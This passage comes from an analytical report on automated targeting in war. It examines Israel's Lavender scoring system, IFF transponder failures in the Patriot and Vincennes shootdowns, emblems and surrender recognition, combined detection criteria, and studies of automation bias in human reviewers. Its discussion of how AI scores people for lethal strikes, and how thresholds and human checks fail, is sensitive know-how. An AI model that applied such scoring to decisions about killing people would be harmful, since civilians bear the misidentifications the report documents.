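About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One of the officers, whom the journalists call B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that it was a man, and had "zero added value as a human". That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man.

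The army usually attacked these people at home, using separate software that signalled when they arrived. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a man was wrongly marked, the strike could therefore kill him and his whole family.

#### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it used no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that a person's inclusion in the database "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification,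 and a commander decides on the strike.

The broad denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200. He described a machine that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, after which "we rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology. The narrower statement about inclusion may well describe the rules accurately. But the officers claim that people ignored or shortened those steps in practice, and a written procedure can't refute that.

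The officers' testimony also has weaknesses, since they are anonymous and disagree about timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is about when others said the army began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tool, or to what extent it was combined with other intelligence. There is good evidence that the military had a system that scored people, but it is less certain how many strikes depended on the score alone.

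#### Moving the threshold

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The effect is easier to see with invented figures. Suppose a territory has a million people, 20,000 of them fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Total marked | Precision |
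|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8,000 | 490 | 8,490 | 94% |
| 80 | 12,000 | 1,960 | 13,960 | 86% |
| 70 | 15,000 | 9,800 | 24,800 | 60% |
| 60 | 17,000 | 29,400 | 46,400 | 37% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 10,840 names, of whom 3,000 (28%) are fighters, compared with 60% for the whole list. An officer who has run out of targets above 80 and turns to the next group is therefore mostly choosing civilians, even if an earlier check of the list above 80 was reassuring. The 90% figure that the officers reported for Lavender applies at best to the threshold in force when the army drew its sample.

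#### Why the error rate is uncertain

Taken at face value, an error rate of 10% among 37,000 marked people would mean 3,700 mistakes. The sampling error is modest. If a check of 300 people found 30 mistakes, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by Lavender as correct. Suppose they approved 90 names out of 100, but 15 of the 90 belonged to civilians on the Hamas government's payroll. The error rate for identifying fighters would then be 25% rather than 10%.

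Human Rights Watch reports that the tool in the 2023 lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers train a model on some known members and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The Lieber Institute describes Lavender instead as supervised learning on labelled data. In 2008 Elkan, whose work on costs came up earlier, and Keith Noto showed what a model trained on the first kind of data can recover. If the known members are a random sample of all members, then

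P(known member | features) = c × P(member | features),

where c is the share of all members who are already known. The model estimates the left side, so its output has to be divided by c. An output of 0.2 means an 80% chance of membership if a quarter of the members are known, but only 40% if half are.

An army that doesn't know how many members exist can't be sure of c. The known members are also unlikely to be a random sample, since B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Outsiders don't know how Lavender's designers dealt with this, but a rating of 80 out of 100 should not be read as an 80% probability without further evidence.

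Tracking people by their phones adds an error that checking the labels would not reveal, because the owner may be labelled correctly while someone else has the phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. If a system classifies the owner correctly 90% of the time and is right about who is holding the phone 90% of the time, it finds a fighter in only about 81% of cases.

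### Whether behaviour is better evidence

Behaviour can distinguish between people who look alike on camera. A shepherd who carries a rifle to protect his flock from wolves is harmless if he is walking away from the fence, and a rule that only counted people as hostile if they approached the fence would spare him. Behaviour can also reveal an attacker whose weapon is hidden, if he cuts a wire or drives at the gate.

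Machines may also judge hostile intent more steadily than frightened or grieving people. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* grants that machine learning is good at this kind of pattern recognition and could in principle make targeting more accurate, provided that analysts and commanders understand how the model reached its results. In Lavender's case, however, the same grieving army chose the labels and lowered the threshold under pressure for more targets, so the system's output still depended on decisions that were not made calmly.

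Against behaviour stands the large amount of innocent conduct that fits the pattern.

| Observed behaviour | Hostile explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fence every evening | Scouting | Walking home from work |
| Runs into a building after a warning | Taking cover to try again | Obeying the warning |
| Ignores a loudspeaker | Determined to attack | Deaf, or speaks another language |
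| Speeds up after warning shots | Car bomb | Panic |
| Changes phones often | Avoiding interception | Lost, broken or shared phones |
| Belongs to a militant's chat group | Fellow member | Relative or neighbour |

War makes some of these signs weaker. Suppose that in peacetime half of militants and 5% of civilians change phones within a few months, a likelihood ratio of ten. If bombing and displacement raise the figures to 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.3, and a model trained on peacetime data will give the sign too much weight just when the army relies on it most. A careful attacker can also avoid showing these signs by keeping one phone and staying out of chat groups.

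The objection is much stronger against association than against conduct, because a person can turn back when warned but cannot stop being a militant's cousin. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* objects to this "systematic social labelling for the purposes of violence" and calls for people to have a right to keep their data out of such systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that the person who receives an unreliable inference may be unable to tell that it is unreliable. A guard can look at a flagged image and see that the object is a hoe, but he has no comparable way to check a score built from thousands of phone records.

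Behaviour is most useful when it is observed close to a hostile act, such as cutting a fence, or when it gives a reason to hold fire on someone who would otherwise look like a target. A contact list may justify an investigation, but it is poor evidence that someone is about to attack.

### The eight entities and what they do

At the depot, software now scores each track after a drone has told everyone near the fence to leave. The threshold is 0.5, and the scores are invented for this example.

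| Entity | Response to the warning | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Bolts away | 0.10 | Ignored |
| Child | Freezes beside the fence | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Farmer with a hoe | Turns back | 0.15 | Ignored |
| Wheelchair user | Continues along the fence, the only firm track | 0.65 | Flagged |
| Guard with a failed transponder | Stops on the patrol route and waits | 0.10 | Ignored |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | Keeps crawling towards the fence | 0.90 | Flagged |
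| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Turns back, planning to return later | 0.20 | Ignored |
| Wounded attacker | Drags himself a little way and stops | 0.70 | Flagged |

A gun that fired based on these scores would hit four entities, only one of them an intruder, for a precision of 25%. The rifle camera's precision was 33%, but it flagged the farmer and the guard, neither of whom would now be hit. The people newly at risk are those who can't follow the drone's instructions.

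Suppose the army then adds phone records. The farmer's nephew fights for the enemy and calls him every week. These calls raise the farmer's score to 0.60, even though he turned back when told to. The man with the bomb left his phone at home, so his score stays at 0.20.

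## Identity signals: passwords, transponders, emblems and surrender

A password or a white flag would let a farmer at a depot signal the system not to fire, even if his phone records make him look like a target. Systems that check for such signals usually combine them with another criterion, as South Korea's SGR-A1 reportedly does with its access code.

A sign can fail in two ways. Someone who deserves protection may be unable to show it, and an attacker may show it falsely.

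### Challenge and reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) lets a radar crew recognise its own side's aircraft. An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or on another aircraft sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified sends back a code. IFF has several modes, which can run in parallel.

| Mode | Users | What a reply shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military, unencrypted | The aircraft sent a military code, which others can copy |
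| 3 | Civil and military | The aircraft sent a code of the kind air traffic controllers assign |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | The transponder holds the right secret key |

In an encrypted mode, the correct reply depends on both the challenge and the key, so an enemy can't simply replay a recorded reply. A valid reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend, unless the enemy has captured a transponder with the key still loaded. Western forces have since moved from Mode 4 to a newer encrypted mode that works on the same principle.

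Silence is much harder to interpret. It may come from an enemy, but also from a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong key. An airliner carries no military key, so it can never give a valid encrypted reply. Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) therefore identifies only friends, and everyone else remains unknown.

If a radar contact doesn't reply to an identification query, the chance that it is hostile depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the performance of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply and missiles never reply. A missile is then 100 times as likely to be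 silent as a friendly aircraft, but there are still more than 40 silent friendly aircraft for each missile, so a silent contact has only about a 2% chance of being a missile.

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, a transponder's silence alone would justify firing only if fewer than one friendly transponder in 36,000 failed. Repeating the challenge helps if interference blocked the first reply, but it provides almost no new information if the transponder is broken, just as repeating a spoken warning a fourth time reveals nothing more about a deaf person.

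| Default when nobody replies | Who is exposed |
|---|---|
| Fire | Friends with faulty equipment, civilians without any, people too badly hurt to answer |
| Hold fire | The people the system is guarding, if attackers stay silent |
| Ask an operator to decide | Either group, depending on what the operator can find out in time |

Wrongly assuming that a contact is friendly can also kill. In January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. In *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, Baldor and Madhani (2024) cite preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base.

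### Two aircraft that Patriot classed as missiles

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent it an identification query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

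The software classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as soon as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

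Problems on both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the identification failure. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit display might not have shown. The RAF had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew would have needed to know that theirs had failed. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. Without that equipment, the battery crew also lacked the wider air picture that could have identified the Tornado.

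American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and the other factors explain why this failure led the crew to fire.

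Eleven days later, on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its headquarters, which wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. This time the label was "tactical ballistic missile", so tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have been enough to prevent the error.

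*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 objects in the war, nine missiles and these two aircraft. That is a precision of 82%. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the error rate is about one in 20,000, which sounds far better. The Defense Science Board calculated that the 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

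In both cases people decided to fire, but they relied on a label from software. Hawley found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training never properly covered this. The crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

| Problem | Recommended change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A transponder can fail without the crew knowing | A cockpit warning for every type of failure | Ministry of Defence |
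| Staff tested IFF only on the ground | A challenge and reply for every aircraft after take-off | Ministry of Defence |
| Mode 4 had performed badly in exercises for years | Find the faults and fix them | Defense Science Board |
| Silence exposes returning aircraft | Safe corridors for flying home | Defense Science Board |
| Patriot ran largely automatically | More operator control, with new displays and training | Defense Science Board, Hawley |

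Safe corridors are useful because they don't depend on the transponder. An enemy who discovers one can fly along it, however.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the Tornado, the airliner was transmitting. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that it sent Mode 3 code 6760, as the control tower had instructed, while climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor.

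The crew of the *Vincennes* believed that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Early in the flight, an operator's console briefly showed a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which intelligence reports had linked to Iran's F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had aimed his interrogator at the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and fighters shared, and the interrogator didn't follow a moving target automatically. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

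| | What the ship's recordings showed | What the crew told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mode 3, code 6760 | An F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending, in the last minute or so |
| Response to warnings | None | None |

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The ship broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but the airliner didn't answer on either. Its pilot was making a routine report to air traffic control on another frequency in roughly the same minute that the missiles hit.

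The crew of the *Vincennes* had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anybody mentioned an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his review that the mistaken code was therefore not a critical error. In his view, the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as he treated an F-14, and an attacker could hide its identity by sending a civilian code or none.

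A civilian code is evidence that an aircraft is an airliner as long as airliners send one more often than attackers do, though Crowe was right that it proves little by itself. Suppose 98% of airliners and 20% of attackers send a civilian code. An airliner is then about five times as likely as an attacker to send one. The Iranian fighters that had threatened American ships that April sent no code, which makes a steady civilian one more reassuring. If a system counts military codes against an aircraft but ignores civilian ones, a transponder can only make an airliner look more like a threat.

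### Friendly fire since 2024

Better equipment has not ended these errors. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and fired at another. All four aviators survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry found repeated IFF failures in the preceding weeks, which the strike group had left largely unaddressed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over the cruiser's combat centre without knowing about the fault, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts. The inquiry concluded that the crew should have recognised them as friendly from other data. The Navy's summary, quoted by Janes, cites poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser objected strongly enough.

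In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command attributed the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences and was still investigating the cause. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles. The case shows that allies still misidentify each other, but neither account reports whether the F-15Es' transponders replied, so it is unclear which safeguard failed.

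### Red crosses and press vests

The red cross and red crescent mark people and places that the law of war protects, such as medics and field hospitals. The emblem only makes the protection visible. An ambulance with no markings is still protected if it is doing medical work, so a weapon that spared only marked ambulances would apply too narrow a rule.

Weapons' sensors may not detect the emblem either. Red and white paint at the same temperature can look identical to a thermal camera. The technical annex to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions therefore recommends putting black primer under the red paint, so that infrared instruments can detect the emblem. The annex also provides for a flashing blue light, a radio signal and a radar transponder code for medical aircraft. Such signals are easier for a machine to recognise than a painted cross, but they fail in the same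 ways as any other transponder.

On 23 March 2025 Israeli troops near Rafah, in Gaza, killed 15 medics and rescue workers. The Israeli military first said that vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. A video from a dead medic's phone then showed marked ambulances with their lights flashing. After an inquiry, the military admitted professional failures and blamed poor night visibility. A general said that flashing lights are harder to see through night-vision equipment. The Palestine Red Crescent rejected the findings. If the general was right, a machine that relied on the same kind of sensor would have the same limitation.

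The ICRC has been working since 2020 on a **digital emblem**, which would mark the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations as protected. In a design from ETH Zurich, a server presents a cryptographically signed statement of its status, which a military hacker can check without revealing that he plans an attack. An international conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the work in 2024, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in 2025. At the end of 2025, the standard was unfinished and no treaty supported the emblem. The emblem is meant for cyberattacks, so it would not protect a medic in the field from gunfire.

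The law of war protects journalists as civilians but gives them no emblem of their own, and the word "PRESS" on a vest is only a custom. Through the depot's camera, letters 10 centimetres high would span four pixels at 50 metres, too few to read. Even a legible marking doesn't guarantee safety. The Al Jazeera reporter Shireen Abu Akleh was wearing a marked vest when she was shot dead in Jenin in 2022, most likely by an Israeli soldier.

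### Raised hands, dropped weapons and wounds

Under the First Additional Protocol, a soldier who is hors de combat keeps his protection only if he refrains from hostile acts and doesn't try to escape. To surrender, he must clearly express his intention, but the treaty requires no particular gesture, so he may raise his hands or wave a white cloth. An unconscious soldier doesn't need to signal surrender to be protected.

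Software can look for some of these signs. Pose-estimation programs find the joints of a body in an image and connect them into a stick figure. An engineer could define surrender as both wrists above the shoulders for two seconds, with no weapon detected nearby. But a man with a broken arm can't meet that definition, and someone about to throw a grenade might nearly meet it. Many of these programs mark the wrist but not the fingers, so the stick figure doesn't show whether a hand is empty.

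A dropped rifle is harder to verify, because the system must detect it leaving the man's hand and then confirm that he has no other weapon. Wounds are harder still to verify, because a man lying motionless may be dying or taking aim.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for a weapon that recognises surrender or injury. The nearest evidence is mixed:

- In Vals AI's tests, some general-purpose models marked surrendering soldiers as targets.
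- DARPA's Triage Challenge has drones and ground robots find casualties at staged disasters and assess their injuries. The robots are looking for people to rescue, so the contest measures a related skill but not whether a weapon would hold its fire.
- In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People were operating the machines, so the case shows that humans can recognise surrender through a drone's camera.

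Even a poor detector of surrender might be worth having, because holding fire can require much less evidence than firing. If killing a surrendering soldier is nine times as bad as sparing one who is still fighting, the gun should hold its fire whenever the probability of surrender exceeds 10%.

Timing limits any surrender detector, because a soldier may surrender after the weapon is launched. The ICRC says commanders must account for foreseeable changes between a weapon's activation and its attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that a weapon's failure to recognise surrender need not rule it out if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact. An artillery shell can't recognise surrender in flight either. His argument is a much weaker defence of a sentry gun, which may have a man in view for several minutes before it fires.

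### When attackers copy the sign

A sign that reliably stops a gun from firing is useful to attackers, who can fake it. Suppose ten soldiers genuinely surrender at the depot in a year. If one attacker also raises his hands as a trick, 91% of the people who raise their hands are really surrendering. If 30 attackers use the trick because they have learned that the gun never fires at raised hands, the share falls to 25%. The army will then be tempted to switch the exception off, which would leave the ten soldiers unprotected because of what the attackers did.

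In November 2022, at Makiivka in eastern Ukraine, Russian soldiers came out of a building and lay down to surrender to Ukrainian troops. Another man then came out and opened fire on the Ukrainians. Later footage showed the men on the ground dead. Russia called the killings an execution, while Ukraine said the surrender was feigned. The video doesn't show exactly how the men died, but any who took no part in a feigned surrender were still protected.

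Medical signs can be abused in the same way. In January 2024 Israeli commandos, some disguised as medical staff, entered a hospital in Jenin and killed three men whom Israel called militants. Such raids give guards more reason to distrust real medical staff.

Authentication can solve part of the problem. A guard's transponder can hold a secret key, and a hospital's server can present a signed certificate. A surrendering enemy can't have a secret key, because surrender has to be open to any soldier who decides to stop fighting. The best substitute is a procedure that is hard to fake, such as leaving weapons behind and following a drone along an open road. This procedure might still fail to stop a bomber, and it would exclude a man too badly wounded to complete it.

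The First Additional Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means feigning protected status to gain the enemy's trust with the intention of betraying it. Its examples include false surrender, feigned wounds and pretending to be a civilian. The prohibition deters some attackers, since every army wants its own soldiers to be able to surrender, but it does little to deter a suicide bomber.

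The law of war treats false transponder signals differently depending on whose code is copied. A fighter that sent an airliner's code to attack a ship would be feigning protected civilian status. Copying an enemy's IFF code is different, because belonging to the opposing army doesn't entitle a soldier to protection under the law of war. The US Defense Department's law of war manual treats the use of enemy codes and passwords as permissible. An army therefore has to rely on encryption, rather than the law, to protect its IFF.

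### The eight entities and the signs they give

Suppose the depot's gun fires at anything moving in the strip unless it receives a friendly code or detects two raised, empty hands. A loudspeaker broadcasts the rule.

| Entity | Sign given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | None | Struck |
| Child | None, too frightened to follow the instruction | Struck |
| Farmer with a hoe | Drops the hoe and raises both hands | Spared |
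| Wheelchair user | Raises one hand and keeps the other on the controls | Struck |
| Guard with a failed transponder | None, he thinks the transponder is answering | Struck |
| Intruder with a visible rifle | None | Struck |
| Intruder with a hidden bomb | Raises both hands | Spared |
| Wounded attacker | Moves, but can't lift his arms | Struck |

The gun strikes six entities, only one of them an intruder, so its precision is 17%. A gun that fired at everything in the open strip had a precision of 25%. The exception lowers precision because it spares one innocent person and one attacker. If the army instead treats silence as a reason to hold fire, the gun spares everyone, including both intruders.

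The guard is in the same position as the Tornado's crew. His transponder worked when he left, and he has had no warning that it stopped. The army could take several measures that don't require the gun to judge his intentions. It could give him a transponder that vibrates when it fails, challenge him again once he is outside the gate, and give him a spoken password, which would still work if the radio failed.

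No password or transponder can help the wounded attacker, because as an enemy he has had no chance to obtain one. The gun would have to recognise his condition from his posture and movements. A rule against firing at anyone lying on the ground would protect him, but it would also protect the intruder crawling with the rifle. A human guard could watch both men and send for a medic, since a man who can barely drag himself along is unlikely to reach the ammunition before help arrives.

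## Combining criteria and adding a human check

At the depot, the rifle camera flags the farmer but not the child, while the behaviour score flags the child but not the farmer. The army could spare both by firing only when both criteria agree. It could also have a person approve each decision. Both checks work best when the parts of the system make different mistakes.

### Two tests together

Suppose two criteria each detect 90% of attackers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless people. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely.

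If the system requires both criteria, the rates multiply. It detects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of attackers and flags 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmless people. If it requires only one, it detects 99% of attackers, because 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, meet neither criterion. It also flags 9.75% of harmless people, because 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, meet neither.

Here is what each rule does with 100,000 people, 100 of them attackers.

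| Rule | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both of two | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Either of two | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |
| Any two of three | 97 | 724 | 12% |

Requiring a target to meet both criteria suits a system that controls a gun, while accepting either criterion suits one that controls a floodlight. Adding a third criterion of the same quality allows a majority rule, which produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed targets than a single criterion does.

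Even so, two criteria are not enough to justify automatic fire on a quiet night. An attacker is 324 times as likely as a harmless person to meet both, but the earlier example required a ratio of 8,991 to one. Three independent criteria would give only 5,832 to one, so the army would need four.

### Why the errors coincide

Four independent criteria are hard to find. If two tests have the same false positive rate f, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on harmless people, the chance that both flag the same harmless person is

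f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

The same formula gives the chance that both detect an attacker, with the detection rate in place of f. The table uses the same ρ for both groups.

| Correlation | Both required: detection, false positives | Either accepted: detection, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81%, 0.25% | 99%, 9.75% |
| 0.1 | 81.9%, 0.7% | 98.1%, 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.5%, 2.6% | 94.5%, 7.4% |
| 1 | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% |

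When a system requires both tests, a correlation of 0.1 between their false positives almost triples the system's false positives compared with independent tests. A correlation of 0.5 raises them more than tenfold, and precision in the example above falls from 24% to about 3%. At a correlation of 1, the second test removes no false positives.

Criteria often fail together because of poor light, which can make a hoe look like a rifle to one program and hide the farmer's raised hands from another. Two programs that read the same picture are also both affected by its blur and blind spots, and if engineers trained them on the same images, they may fail to recognise the same things. If the depot's map is out of date and leaves out a new footpath, a rule about trespassing and a rule about unusual routes will both count against the villagers who use it. An attacker can also deliberately make several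 criteria fail at once by carrying a hoe and walking like a farmer.

Testing each criterion separately can't reveal the combined system's false positive rate. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 1,200 error-free trials of the combined system to support a rate below 0.25%, and those trials would have to include some in fog, some in darkness and some with farmers present.

### Staged systems

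Many systems run their tests in sequence. A fast, sensitive test examines everything, and a slower, stricter one examines only what the first test flags. Suppose a ground sensor at the depot detects 99% of attackers and flags 10% of harmless people, and a camera detects 90% of attackers and flags 1% of harmless people. With the same 100,000 people and independent errors, the sensor flags 99 attackers and 9,990 others. The camera then examines about 10,000 people instead of 100,000 and flags 89 attackers and 100 others.

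When a camera checks only what a sensor has detected, the sensor has to be sensitive because the camera check won't catch an attacker the sensor missed. Likewise, a guard who looks only at alerts won't catch an attacker who didn't trigger one.

A machine can also decide the easy cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives a method for choosing which cases to refer. For each object, the method calculates how much lower the expected loss would be if a human made the decision instead of the machine. It refers the objects with the largest differences, and adjusts the number referred because people make more mistakes when they are busy.

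One experiment used a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed and identification response, and followed a decision tree to label each object hostile or not. The machine used a simpler tree. With 14 valid participants, the experiment's method for choosing which cases to refer produced significantly lower costs than referring cases at random.

### The reviewer as another classifier

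A human reviewer, like a camera, has a detection rate and a false positive rate. When followed correctly, the human decision tree in the radar experiment detected 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. The machine's rates were 81% and 18%.

The human advantage depended on having enough time. Each object took about 12 seconds, so a participant could finish about ten in a two-minute round. Kaza and colleagues had the system label any unfinished objects roughly at random. If a participant received 15 objects and finished ten, the expected rates would be about 75% and 20%, both slightly worse than the machine's. A simple model of this kind matched the measured rates to within ten percentage points, although only 18 of the first experiment's 28 participants gave usable data.

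A human check depends as much on what the reviewer sees as on how long they have. Kaza and colleagues assume that the human doesn't see the machine's evidence and that, for any given object, the two make errors independently. Under those assumptions, if a person checked everything the machine flagged, the pair would wrongly flag 0.18 × 0.046, or 0.8%, of harmless objects. Lavender's reviewers, with 20 seconds per target, reportedly checked little beyond a voice, and the Patriot crews saw an aircraft already labelled a missile.

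A correct veto must also reach the people who act. The chance that a false alarm still leads to action is

1 − P(reviewer rejects it) × P(the veto arrives in time).

If the reviewer rejects 95% of false alarms and 80% of those rejections reach the responders, 24% of false alarms still lead to action. Rejecting every false alarm would reduce that only to 20%, whereas delivering every rejection would reduce it to 5%. At Kenwood High School, reviewers rejected the alert before police set out, but the rejection did not get through.

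### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output, which can lead people to act on bad advice or to do nothing because no alert came. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how often people followed bad advice in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

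| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box, people changed 65% of their answers that differed from it. People were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

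Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. Deferring to the advice was also understandable, because the participants were unsure of their memories, received no feedback, and had no way to discover that the advice was random. An operator judging an unfamiliar score may be in a similar position.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task from an earlier nine-country experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the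 cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or under and had some university education.

In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

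The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which is harder to accept. Only about half the advice was correct, so they would have had to reject correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should usually have matched their first answer. The 45% therefore probably includes trials in which people kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

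Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but their design can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and no one in either group faced combat. The study also did not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no alert.

Speed may increase the bias. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports that individual operators averaged 87.1% accuracy when an instant AI cue was correct, and 50.2% when the cue was false and the workload was high. The workload itself may account for some of that drop.

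The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the largest effect came where participants couldn't look at the evidence again. Suppose the reviewer in the radar example now sees the machine's label. If false labels change the reviewer's mind as often as they changed the cadets' minds, about 8% of the time, the machine and reviewer together wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless objects instead of 0.8%. At the 58% rate from the robot laboratory, they wrongly flag 10.8%.

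Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Asking for a first answer is not enough by itself, because both their participants and the cadets gave one and some still changed it. A first answer helps more if the reviewer can also go back to the original evidence.

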